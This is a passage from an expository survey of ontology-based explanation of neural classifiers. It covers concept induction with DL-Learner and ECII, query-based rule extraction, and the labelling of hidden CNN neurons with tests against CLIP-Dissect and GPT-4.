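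The two conditions also allow useless answers. OWL lets a class list its members by name, so a class that lists the positive examples would meet both conditions. Programs avoid this by restricting the form of the expressions and preferring short ones.

Often no permitted expression meets both conditions, and the program has to settle for the best approximation. Sarker and Hitzler score an expression by its accuracy:

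accuracy(*C*) = (positives that *C* covers + negatives that *C* does not cover) / all examples

An example counts as covered if *K* entails that it belongs to *C*. A reasoner tests this by deduction, although the overall search is inductive. The class of everything covers every example, so its accuracy equals the share of positives, while the empty class covers none, so its accuracy equals the share of negatives. One of these two accuracies is always at least 0.5, so an expression that scores below 0.5 is worse than a trivial answer.

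### A search over six photographs

Sarker and colleagues tried concept induction on photographs from ADE20K, a collection of about 20,000 images with human annotations of each image's scene and objects. In their first test, they used three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three of indoor warehouses as negative examples.

| Photograph | Recorded objects |
|---|---|
| *p*₁ (outdoor) | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
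| *p*₂ (outdoor) | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| *p*₃ (outdoor) | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| *n*₁ (indoor) | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| *n*₂ (indoor) | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| *n*₃ (indoor) | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

Sarker and colleagues used the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), a general-purpose ontology with about 25,000 terms, as background knowledge. They matched each kind of object to a SUMO class, or added a class at a suitable place in the hierarchy, and linked each photograph to its objects with the relation "contains".

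The search program was DL-Learner, which uses a refinement operator to turn one candidate expression into several new ones. DL-Learner scores these, keeps the best and refines them again. The example is small enough to do by hand, by starting from ⊤ (the class of everything) and making the expression more specific.

| Candidate | Photographs covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | all six | 3/6 |
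| ∃contains.Box | *p*₁, *n*₂ | 3/6 |
| ∃contains.Door | *p*₁, *p*₃ | 5/6 |
| ∃contains.Road | *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ | 6/6 |

The candidate with the door misses *p*₂. Making it more specific cannot fix this, because a more specific class never covers more photographs. Adding an alternative gives ∃contains.(Door ⊔ Tree), which covers all three outdoor warehouses and none of the indoor ones. This class has the same perfect accuracy as the candidate with the road, but it is longer and looks contrived. DL-Learner ranks shorter solutions higher, so it places the candidate with the road above this one.

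The ontology adds candidates that no annotator wrote down. Roads are a kind of transitway in SUMO, so a reasoner can deduce that each outdoor photograph contains a transitway. The description ∃contains.Transitway also scores 6/6. A search that moves from general classes to specific ones would reach this description before the one for roads.

### What the first experiments found

DL-Learner returned ten expressions for the warehouses. Three refer to recorded objects, namely a window, a road or a building. Five use broader SUMO classes: Transitway, LandTransitway, Roadway, LandArea and SelfConnectedObject. The last two are ∀contains.¬Floor, which describes photographs without a floor, and ∀contains.¬Ceiling, which describes photographs without a ceiling.

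Some of these expressions depend on what the knowledge base leaves out. SUMO defines a self-connected object as one that does not consist of two or more disconnected parts. Sarker and colleagues explain that the expression covers the outdoor warehouses because roads belong to this class. But *n*₂ contains a box, which is as connected as a road. The expression can exclude *n*₂ only because the knowledge base does not entail that boxes are self-connected. The two expressions about absence have a related problem, since they cover the outdoor warehouses only if the program treats anything unrecorded as absent.

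Four more tests used workrooms, markets and mountains. One solution for distinguishing four workrooms from eight warehouses was ∃contains.(DurableGood ⊓ ¬ForestProduct). Durable goods in SUMO include furniture, machinery and appliances, and one of the warehouse photographs shows timber. When the two groups were swapped, DL-Learner found ∀contains.(¬Furniture ⊓ ¬IndustrialSupply). Excluding furniture alone was not enough, because SUMO does not count a shelf as furniture. Sarker and colleagues take this as a sign of how much an explanation depends on its ontology's categories.

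The solution for eight markets was ∃contains.SentientAgent, since people appear in all of them. A man driving a forklift also appears in one of the warehouse photographs, but the annotations omit him. Sarker and colleagues suggest that a person supervising a classifier could notice such an omission in the explanation and correct the decision. For four mountains, DL-Learner found ∃contains.BodyOfWater, because every mountain in the set had a river or a lake. A supervisor who knows that many mountains have neither could expect the classifier to make mistakes.

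Sarker and colleagues presented this work as a proof of concept and called the results "very preliminary". They hoped that background knowledge would make explanations shorter than the long lists of rules that earlier methods extracted from networks. The scene labels in the experiments came with ADE20K, and the researchers treated them as the output of a trained network, although they did not use one. The expressions therefore describe differences between kinds of scene, and a real network might distinguish the same scenes in other ways.

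### Speed against accuracy

DL-Learner calls a reasoner every time it scores a candidate, which becomes slow with a large ontology. According to Sarker and Hitzler, a single run on the ADE20K scenes can easily take over two hours, and a thorough study would need thousands of runs. They therefore wrote ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Instances), which calls the reasoner only once per run:

1. ECII adds a limited number of ready-made expressions to the ontology and gives each a name.
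2. The reasoner works out which individuals belong to which named classes.
3. ECII combines the named classes into candidates and scores them with operations on sets, such as intersection and union.

The third step makes ECII fast but also introduces errors. ECII treats every individual that is not a known floor as certainly not a floor. It also searches only certain forms of expression. A typical part of a candidate describes an object that belongs to one class and to none of a few others, such as Building ⊓ ¬(House ⊔ Church). By default, ECII keeps only the 50 best combinations at each stage.

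Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs on standard test problems and on four sets of ADE20K scenes. A full reasoner computed the accuracies below and rechecked ECII's answers.

| Problem | Axioms in ontology | DL-Learner: seconds | ECII: seconds | DL-Learner: accuracy | ECII: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski's trains | 273 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Moral Reasoner | 4,666 | 0.1 | 5.47 | 1.000 | 0.785 |
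| Scenes I | 4,714 | 577 | 2 | 0.926 | 0.416 |
| Scenes II | 7,300 | 983 | 21 | 1.000 | 0.673 |
| Scenes III | 12,193 | 4,500 (time limit) | 51 | 0.375 | 0.937 |
| Scenes IV | 47,468 | 4,500 (time limit) | 116 | 0.375 | not computed |

DL-Learner's running time depends on more than the size of the ontology, because it stops as soon as it finds a perfect expression. On the easier problems it found one almost at once. For Moral Reasoner, the perfect expression was the single class "guilty". ECII did not find it and returned longer expressions, one of which combined "guilty" with two negated classes.

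On the second set of scenes, which corresponds to the 2017 experiments, ECII was about 47 times faster, but its expressions misclassified about a third of the examples. On the first set, its average accuracy was 0.416, lower than the better of the two trivial answers would have scored. ECII's own quick score for the first set was 0.744, so a user without a full reasoner would have trusted the results far too much. Sarker and Hitzler suggest rechecking the most promising candidates with a full reasoner, which would use up some of the time saved.

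On the third set, DL-Learner ran for 75 minutes and found nothing better than ∃imageContains.⊤, the class of images that contain something. ECII found a far better description in less than a minute. On the largest ontology, the full reasoner could not even check ECII's expressions.

### Following links in public data

DL-Learner and ECII need a complete ontology before they start. Dedalo, by Tiddi and colleagues, instead gathers its background knowledge during the search. It uses linked data, which are public datasets whose entries point to entries in other datasets, so a program can follow the links from one dataset to another. The Open University, where Dedalo was developed, describes it as a form of inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that also inspired DL-Learner.

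Dedalo looks for something that the members of a group have in common by following links from each one. If the group is the weeks when web searches for a fantasy series peak, a useful path might lead from each week to a television episode first shown that week, and then to the series. Following every link would be impractical because the number of paths multiplies with each step, so Dedalo uses A* search, a standard algorithm that always extends the path with the lowest total score, which combines the steps already taken with an estimate of those remaining.

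The Open University lists other uses for it, including explaining why certain researchers wrote papers together, why keywords cluster and what economic factors a group of countries shares. These patterns need not come from a trained classifier. The peaks in web searches have causes in the world that public data may well record, but a classifier's outputs also have causes inside the classifier, which no public dataset describes. Following more links is also risky, because any small group of weeks or countries will share some properties by chance.

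### Rules as database queries

An if-then rule resembles a database query. For the rule "if a patient has a cough, the classifier recommends seeing a doctor", the matching query returns every patient with a cough. Finding a rule that fits a classifier's outputs then means finding a query whose answers are the examples with a given label. Database researchers call this problem query reverse engineering. Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues apply it to classifiers in *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*.

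The researchers start from what they call an explanation dataset, which contains examples that the classifier can process, such as sound recordings, and a description of each in terms that the user understands. An ontology connects the terms. The researchers run the classifier on the examples and collect the set *S* of those that receive the label in question. A query *q* expresses a condition, and its certain answers are the examples for which the ontology and the descriptions together entail that condition. If *A* is the set of certain answers, the rule based on *q* is correct when every example in *A* receives the label, that is, when *A* ⊆ *S*.

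A correct rule may cover very little, so Liartis and colleagues use three further measures, where |*A*| is the number of examples in *A*:

- precision = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*A*|
- recall = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|
- degree = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*A* ∪ *S*|

In the running example, a classifier uses the sound of coughs to predict who should seek medical advice. Doctors report that patient 1 has a sore throat, patient 2 has dyspnoea (shortness of breath), and patient 3 has both. Patient 4 has a sore throat and a dry cough, and patient 5 has a sore throat and a loose cough. The ontology, taken from the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, groups coughs and dyspnoea under lung findings. The classifier recommends medical advice for patients 3, 4 and 5.

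| Condition | Certain answers | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat and a lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cough | 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Dyspnoea | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The first condition matches the classifier exactly, and it can be stated only because the ontology groups coughs with dyspnoea. The rule about sore throats is not correct, since patient 1 is an exception. Liartis and colleagues keep such rules and list their exceptions.

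The queries use only "and" and "there is", so they can describe several objects and the relations among them but cannot express alternatives or absence. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the descriptions record short lines and which of them cross. The best rule for the digit 0 describes six lines by their position and angle, with four crossings between them. The correct rules for the digit 1 cover few of the images that the network labelled 1, because a single line down the middle could belong to almost any digit and a query cannot add that there are no other lines.

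### Merging descriptions

In an earlier method, Dervakos, Menis-Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs*, generated all queries of a certain shape up to a chosen depth and compared their answers. The number of such queries grows exponentially with the vocabulary. Liartis and colleagues work upwards from the examples instead:

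1. For each example with the label, the program writes the most specific query possible, which contains everything known about that example.
2. It merges the two most similar queries into one that covers both, keeping as much detail as it can.
3. It repeats the merging until one query is left, and records every query on the way.

For the coughs, patients 4 and 5 are the most similar pair. Both have a sore throat, and one has a dry cough while the other has a loose cough, so the merged condition is a sore throat and a cough. Merging this with patient 3's description broadens "cough" to "lung finding", which gives the first condition in the table.

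If each merge keeps all the detail that the two queries share, the final merged query is at least as specific as any query that returns all the labelled examples. Every such query therefore returns at least the same answers as the final query, so the final query has the fewest possible exceptions of these queries. If some query matches the classifier exactly on these examples, the final query does too.

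The guarantee takes a lot of computation, because an exact merge may pair every object in one query with every object in the other. Ten descriptions of five objects each could produce a query with 5¹⁰ objects, or nearly ten million. Most of these are redundant, but finding a shortest equivalent query is itself a hard problem. Liartis and colleagues offer two versions that need less computation but give up the guarantee. One rejects any merged query above a size limit, and the other matches objects greedily, one pair at a time. All versions require an ontology whose consequences for the examples fit into a finite list of facts.

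Merging tends to leave superfluous conditions in the rules. On a table of 8,124 mushrooms, the rules the program produced from 1,000 examples agreed perfectly with a small neural network but had 14 conditions on average. RuleMatrix, a method that works directly on tables, reached 99.9 percent agreement with an average of 1.33 conditions.

### Testing the rules on biased classifiers

CLEVR-Hans3 is a set of artificial images of coloured solids, designed to teach classifiers a known bias. Every image in class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images the large cube is always grey, but in the test images its colour varies. A network that Liartis and colleagues trained on the training images recognised only 118 of the 750 test images in class 1.

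The correct rule with the highest recall for class 1 required a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object. The researchers then removed conditions one at a time. Without the metal object, the rule was still correct and covered 93 of the 125 images that the network had put in class 1, up from 83. Without the colour grey, it covered 108 of them but also 547 images that the network had put in other classes, so the colour mattered but the metal object did not. For class 3, which has no built-in bias, the best rule was the true definition of the class. The two images that were exceptions to this rule both contained a large grey cube.

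Dervakos and colleagues compared their earlier method with two programs that extract rules from tables, again using a network trained on these images. Their method produced four rules that agreed with the network on 85 percent of the images. Skope-Rules produced 20 rules that agreed on 77 percent, and RuleMatrix produced 42 that agreed on 58 percent. Tables represent such images poorly because they have to list the objects in a fixed order.

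The rules found for photographs were more surprising. Liartis and colleagues studied a network that sorts images into 365 kinds of scene, focusing on "desert road" and "desert sand", the two labels it confused most often. The best single condition for "desert road" was that the image shows an animal, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. Roads and vehicles were associated with "desert sand". Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network supported both associations, and the researchers suspect that mislabelled training images caused them.

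A strange rule may also come from the descriptions. Dervakos and colleagues found that one network labelled images with surfboards as aquatic animals, and further checks supported this. For another network, however, the rule for wild animals required a plant, a nose and an ear. They traced the nose and ear to the annotators, who had recorded these parts in only some images.

### The reviewers' objection

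Rafael Penaloza reviewed an earlier version, *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of queries*, for the journal *Semantic Web*, which published the reviews. He objected that the descriptions play no part in the classifier's decisions. Only the program that writes the rules uses them, so he considered it "a huge leap of faith" to assume that they correspond to features the classifier uses. If every recording of a patient with a sore throat happened to be short, and the classifier recommended medical advice for short recordings, the program would report a rule about sore throats. Penaloza added that combining properties makes this worse, because fewer examples share each combination, so a perfect match by chance is more likely.

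Penaloza had raised the same concern in the previous round. Liartis and colleagues replied that nothing guarantees a link between the descriptions and the classifier's features, but argued that the rules are still useful indicators of its behaviour. They added that users decide what to look for by choosing the vocabulary, and that a developer and a doctor would choose different terms. Penaloza was not persuaded. A second reviewer agreed that the descriptions and the classifier's real grounds could be completely unrelated, but still considered the method a valuable tool. The journal rejected that version, and a revised one appeared later.

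The published version includes the case of the short recordings as a limitation and mentions that "summary of predictions" may be a better name than "explanation" for such rules. Liartis and colleagues suggest testing the rules on new examples and comparing them with other methods, as they did with the heat maps. New examples can reveal a chance match, but not a confusion between two properties that always occur together. If sore throats and short recordings also coincide in the new examples, the rule will pass the test.

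The experiment with the grey cubes suggests a better safeguard, which is to vary the suspect feature in the test data. The large cube's colour varied in the test images, so the researchers could compare grey cubes with others and see the network's outputs change. To do the same for coughs, an explanation dataset would need long recordings of sore throats and short recordings of healthy throats. But somebody has to think of recording length first and include it in the vocabulary.

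### Molecules and graph neural networks

Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, tried to connect concept induction more closely to the learner. They used a graph neural network, which takes a set of points and the connections between them as input. Here the points were atoms and the connections were chemical bonds, and the network predicted whether a molecule causes mutations in a species of bacteria.

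The existing program GNNExplainer finds the small part of a molecule that most influences the network's output. It outputs a set of atoms and bonds, and a user has to recognise that, for example, six of the atoms form a carbon ring. Himmelhuber and colleagues translated the molecules into an ontology of chemical structures and ran DL-Learner in two ways. The first compared whole molecules that the network had labelled "mutagenic" with the others. The second compared only the parts that GNNExplainer had selected.

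They learned from 530 molecules and kept every expression with an accuracy above 0.5, 14 for "mutagenic" and 12 for "nonmutagenic". One of them, ∃hasStructure.Phenanthrene, refers to a structure of three fused rings that chemists know as a strong sign of mutagenicity. Users could not have identified this structure from GNNExplainer's output.

The threshold was very low. The two labels were equally common, so a class that covers every molecule would have scored 0.5. The expressions for "mutagenic" learned from whole molecules averaged 0.56. One of them was "has a carbon atom", which is true of practically every organic molecule and so cannot distinguish mutagenic molecules from nonmutagenic ones. The expressions for "mutagenic" learned from the selected parts averaged 0.77. For "nonmutagenic", using the selected parts did not improve the score.

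To explain the output for one molecule, a reasoner checks which of the learned expressions apply to it and returns a justification for each. For example, the expression "has a ring of size five" applies to one molecule because the molecule contains a hetero-aromatic ring of five atoms, and all such rings are rings of size five. The reasoner deduces that the expression applies to the molecule, but the expression is only statistically associated with the network's label.

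Himmelhuber and colleagues also measured what share of the atoms and bonds in a justification lies within the part that GNNExplainer selected. They call this share fidelity, although it measures agreement with GNNExplainer and not with the network's outputs. On 800 test molecules, it averaged 0.96 for correct predictions of "mutagenic" and 0.66 for wrong ones. For "nonmutagenic", the averages were 0.82 and 0.44. A low share may therefore indicate a wrong prediction, though only 55 of the predictions were wrong. The measure also partly answers Penaloza's objection, because it compares the explanation with something computed from the network. However, it is only as reliable as GNNExplainer, which the researchers assume is accurate.

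### Which descriptions people prefer

An expression can separate two groups of images perfectly and still strike people as a bad description. Widmer and colleagues tested this in 2023, and Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, repeated the test with a language model added. Both studies used the same 45 pairs of groups from ADE20K. Each pair had eight images of one kind of scene, such as bakeries, and eight of another, such as apartment buildings. Participants saw both groups and two lists of seven terms, and chose the list that better represented what the first group had and the second lacked.

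Widmer and colleagues compared lists of terms made by people, lists produced by ECII, and lists that were partly random. For the human lists, three people looked at the images and suggested terms. Terms that all three suggested came first, then those from two, and randomly chosen suggestions filled any remaining places. ECII produced its lists from the recorded objects, using Wikipedia's hierarchy of categories as its ontology. Participants chose the human list over ECII's 87 percent of the time, and they preferred ECII's lists to the partly random ones.

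Barua and colleagues replaced the partly random lists with lists from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 received the names of the recorded objects but not the images. 265 participants remained after attention checks.

| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human against ECII | Human | 83% |
| Human against GPT-4 | Human | 69% |
| GPT-4 against ECII | GPT-4 | 63% |

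The averages hide large differences between the pairs. GPT-4's list beat the human one in 8 of the 45 pairs but lost to ECII's in 12. For the bakeries, ECII listed "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall". Ceilings and floors score well in concept induction because they separate the inside of a bakery from the outside of an apartment building, but they aren't what makes a place a bakery. GPT-4 listed terms such as "bakery shop" and "pastry display", and participants preferred its list even to the human one, which included "woman".

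GPT-4's typical mistake was to list a term unrelated to the images. For a group of beauty salon images, it listed "public transport", probably because the object names it received included "streetcar" and "tram" next to "swivel chair". ECII's list won that comparison by 66 votes to 22. ECII scores every term against the objects recorded for each group, whereas nothing checked GPT-4's terms. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so newer ones would probably come closer to the human lists.

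Participants in both studies judged descriptions of images. They did not have to predict a classifier's output or find its mistakes. If a network recognised bakeries by their ceilings, ECII's list would be the better explanation, even though it was unpopular with participants.

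## Labelling hidden neurons with ontology classes

The two groups of examples that concept induction needs can come from the activations of a single neuron instead of the learner's outputs, as in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023). Images that activate the neuron strongly are the positive examples, and images that activate it weakly or not at all are the negative ones. The class expression that separates them is a hypothesis about what the neuron detects. The user picks a neuron and the program looks for a concept, whereas with mapping networks the user picks a concept and trains a detector to find it among many neurons.

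Penaloza's objection still applies in part. The groups now come from inside the network, but the neuron may respond to a property that the annotators did not record.

### From activations to a candidate label

Dalal and colleagues trained several convolutional networks to sort ADE20K photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, highways and skyscrapers. They kept the network with the highest accuracy on validation images, 86.5 percent. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons, which they tried to label one by one:

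1. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded every neuron's activation.
2. For each neuron, they took the photographs that reached at least 80 percent of its highest activation as positive examples, and those that reached at most 20 percent as negative ones. They left out the rest.
3. They linked each photograph to the objects that annotators had recorded in it, and matched the objects' names to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia. They did not use the names of the scenes.
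4. ECII searched for class expressions that separate the two groups, and the one with the highest score became the neuron's label.

Fourteen of the neurons did not activate for any photograph, so the procedure produced 50 labels. Neuron 1, for example, had a maximum activation of 10.90. Its positive examples were the photographs that activated it at 8.72 or more, its negative examples were those that activated it at 2.18 or less, and its label was "cross walk". Some labels join two classes with "and", such as "footboard, chain".

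All 50 labels scored above 0.96 on ECII's accuracy measure, but this is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Few photographs bring a neuron close to its maximum activation, so the negative examples can far outnumber the positive ones, and even the empty class would then score close to 1. A large vocabulary also makes it likely that some class fits by chance.

### Testing the labels on new images

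Dalal and colleagues tested each label on images they had not used to choose it. They entered the label into Google Images and collected up to 200 results. They used 80 percent of these to check the label and kept the other 20 percent for a statistical test. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80 percent of the images in the first set activated the neuron.

The search for crosswalks returned 233 images, of which 186 went into the first set. Neuron 1 responded to 165 of these (88.7 percent), which confirmed its label. Twenty of the 50 labels were confirmed. The table shows a few confirmed and unconfirmed labels.

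| Neuron | Label | ECII's score | Images of the label that activate the neuron | Other images that activate it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | yes |
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% | yes |
| 0 | building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% | yes |
| 43 | central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | yes |
| 6 | dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% | no |
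| 60 | paper towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | no |

The two rejected labels in the table have the highest scores from ECII. Without new images, a user would have trusted them most.

The confirmation step uses only images of the label, so a neuron that responds to almost everything can pass with almost any label. Neuron 43 responds to 85 percent of images found with other labels, which is already above the threshold. The statistical test, called the Mann-Whitney U test, ranks the remaining images by how strongly they activate the neuron and checks whether images of the label rank higher than the others by more than chance would explain. For neuron 1, the 47 remaining crosswalk images had an average activation of 4.17, against 0.67 for the others, and the probability of so large a difference by chance was below 0.00001. All of the 20 confirmed labels except "building" passed at the usual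 5 percent level, including the one for neuron 43, which responds to most images but more strongly to central reservations.

Neuron 1's errors suggest what else may activate it. Most of the crosswalk images that failed to activate it were computer-generated, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. Some of the images that did activate it came from searches for terms other than "cross walk", including "central reservation", "road, car" and "fire hydrant". Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of a road triggered the response.

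ECII's top-ranked label is sometimes the wrong one to test. For neuron 50, the top-ranked label was "night table", which failed with 65.6 percent, while the second-ranked label, "pillow", passed with 99.4 percent. Across all neurons, 14 second-ranked labels were confirmed, and all 14 passed the statistical test.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and another collection of scenes, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the statistical test. The method therefore works on more than one network, but some of the labels add little information. Six of the 32 are "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise. Another label, "broccoli, cheese", passed both tests easily, although none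 of the ten scenes is defined by food. Its neuron may respond to kitchens or laid tables, where food often appears.

### How often a labelled neuron responds to something else

The 2023 paper states that an image "activates" a neuron in these tests if it brings the neuron to at least 80 percent of its maximum, but this is inconsistent with the paper's own figures. It reports that 43 of the 47 remaining crosswalk images activated neuron 1. If each of those 43 had reached the 80 percent threshold of 8.72, the average activation would have been at least 7.9, but the paper reports 4.17. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, list the same percentages as the share of images with any activation above zero. A confirmed label therefore means that most images of the labelled thing produce some response in the neuron, perhaps a weak one.

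The 2024 analysis examines whether a user could tell from the active neurons what the network has detected in an image. This depends as much on false alarms as on correct detections. Neuron 0, labelled "building", responds to 72.3 percent of images without buildings. Counting only activations above 40 percent of the maximum reduces this to 12.0 percent, and raising the threshold to 60 percent reduces it to 2.3 percent.

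A higher threshold also misses more of the images that show the labelled thing. For neuron 1, 40 percent of the maximum activation is 4.36. The median activation for the remaining crosswalk images was 4.13, so this threshold would miss at least half of them.

Combining neurons with related labels can reduce false alarms while keeping most correct detections. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 all have labels that include "skyscraper", and each responds to between 52 and 70 percent of images without skyscrapers. All three respond together to only 29.1 percent of such images, but to 95.4 percent of images with skyscrapers. Requiring neuron 26 to respond as well reduces false alarms to 13.1 percent and correct detections to 80.6 percent. This fits the common view that networks spread information over groups of neurons. Testing every group is impossible, since 64 neurons form about 2⁶⁴ groups, so Dalal and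 colleagues tried only groups with related labels.

They call the share of unrelated images that activate a neuron the label's error margin, and interpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the label "buffet" on neuron 62, the margin is 12.4 percent at a threshold of 20 percent of the neuron's maximum activation, so they conclude that at most about 12.4 percent of detections at this level are wrong. This does not follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 10 of 1,000 images show a buffet, the neuron will respond to about 123 of the other 990. Even if it also responds to all 10 buffet images, more than nine in ten of its detections will be wrong.

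The margins also vary between collections of images. Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after crowd workers had added missing annotations. They report significantly fewer false alarms than on the Google images for 72 of 132 combinations of label and threshold. But at the 20 percent threshold, the margin rose from 12.4 to 25.8 percent for "buffet" and from 6.8 to 16.4 percent for "cross walk".

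### Comparison with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared concept induction with two other ways of proposing labels for neurons in the same network. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. It then picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations, and it needs no annotations. The second method gave GPT-4 the names of the objects in the positive and negative examples and asked what distinguished the two groups. The prompt included only one negative example per kind of scene to keep it short.

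The researchers ran the same tests on all the labels, using new images. They also trained classifiers, similar to mapping networks, to detect each proposed concept from the activations of all 64 neurons. The last column gives the average accuracy of the linear classifiers.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Of these, statistically significant | Different confirmed labels | Accuracy of concept classifiers |
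|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 | 87.6% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction performed best, but this depends on the measure. GPT-4 labelled the most neurons, while concept induction found the largest number of distinct labels. Many of GPT-4's labels were names of scenes that the network had learned to output, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen". A neuron labelled "bedroom" is less informative than one labelled "night table" to a user who wants to know how the network recognises a bedroom.

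The concept classifiers do not show a clear winner either, since concept induction and CLIP-Dissect performed almost equally well. Dalal and colleagues point out that CLIP-Dissect had only 22 concepts, and that the best 22 of concept induction's 69 averaged 96.0 percent. But selecting the best results afterwards would raise any method's average.

The classifiers show how little a single neuron may reveal. Neuron 60 did not respond to any of the images for its label, "paper towels, jar", but a classifier using all 64 neurons detected paper towels with 92 percent accuracy.

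More than one label can pass every test for the same neuron. Concept induction labelled neuron 18 "slope", CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dining" and GPT-4 labelled it "outdoor scenery". All three were confirmed and statistically significant, although dining rooms and slopes have little in common. The neuron responds to roughly 70 percent of all the images, and each label may describe part of what activates it.

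These results apply to the models of the time. Current language models can examine the images themselves instead of a list of objects, so a new comparison could turn out differently. Concept induction would still have the advantage that a user can check how ECII arrived at a label and can replace the hierarchy with one for a specialised field. Its main drawback, the need for annotated images, would also remain.

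### Textures in agricultural images

A vocabulary of objects cannot describe a neuron that responds to stripes or rough surfaces. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replace the objects with measurements of the image, and study networks that recognise crops, weeds and plant diseases. Earlier work had shown that some of these networks can classify a patch of only 20 by 20 pixels, cut from a corner or the centre of a photograph. On the WeedCrop collection, they classified 91 percent of such patches correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most patches show little or nothing of the plant, so the networks must have learned to use the background, which is known as context bias.

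The researchers described each patch with up to 338 measurements, grouped into families such as edges, textures and shapes. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in an ontology, so that a class expression could describe, for example, patches with a low value for a certain texture measurement. They selected 50 neurons from each of three layers in four types of network. For each neuron and family of measurements, DL-Learner searched for a description of the patches that activate the neuron strongly.

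This search used 70 percent of the patches, and validation used the rest. Each pair of neuron and description had to pass the Mann-Whitney test and have an effect size of at least 0.33. The effect size was the probability that a patch fitting the description activates the neuron more than a patch that does not fit it, minus the probability of the reverse.

Of 105,000 combinations, 77,027 produced a description and 48,013 were suitable for testing. Of the pairs tested, 13,164 (27.4 percent) were validated. If all the descriptions were unrelated to the neurons, about 2,400 pairs would still have passed the Mann-Whitney test at the 5 percent level, so chance can account for some of the validated pairs but not most.

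The average validation rate was 40.2 percent in the middle layers, 26.9 percent in somewhat deeper ones and 12.0 percent in the deepest. Part of this decline comes from the study's design. The researchers tested the two most successful families of measurements, edges and Gabor filters (which respond to stripes of a given width and direction), only in the middle layers, because they followed the advice of Claude Sonnet, a language model, on which families suited which layers. But the rate also fell within families that they tested at all three depths. For one family of texture measurements, it fell from 55.2 to 46.6 and then 33.6 percent. This would be expected if deep layers respond more to objects than to textures, so a low rate in a deep layer may mean only that the vocabulary is wrong for it.

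Stronger context bias did not go with a higher validation rate.

| Image collection | Accuracy on patches, in points above chance | Validated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

Five collections are too few to establish a trend. Even with more, a trend might not appear, because the validation rate measures how well the chosen vocabulary describes the neurons, not how much the network relies on the background. For example, the study did not test colour histograms, because Claude had recommended them only for earlier layers. A network that recognised a crop by the colour of the soil could therefore be strongly biased and still produce few validated pairs.

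### From association to cause

A confirmed label helps predict how a neuron will respond to new images. For example, a new photograph of a crosswalk will probably activate neuron 1, and more strongly than most other photographs will. Showing that the crosswalk itself causes the response, rather than the road around it, requires separate evidence, as does showing that the response affects the network's output.

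The second claim is fairly easy to test by changing the neuron's activation and watching the output. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this for groups of neurons in the train networks, and corrected most of the outputs they targeted. In the scene network, the neurons are in the last hidden layer, so the score for each scene is a weighted sum of their activations. If the weight between neuron 1 and "street" is close to zero, the neuron has almost no effect on that score, however reliably it responds to crosswalks. Dalal and colleagues partly addressed this in the agricultural study by selecting neurons whose activations correlate with the network's confidence, but a correlation doesn't show that a neuron affects the output. They leave experiments that alter or remove features to future work.

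Testing the first claim means changing the image, for example by removing only the crosswalk. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a measure that does this, the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019. It compares a classifier's outputs with a concept present and absent, using a generative model to alter the images. A neuron's activation could be compared in the same way. The result depends on the quality of the generative model, because if the model also blurs the road when it removes the crosswalk, either change could explain the difference.

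## Simplifying extracted rules and surrogate trees

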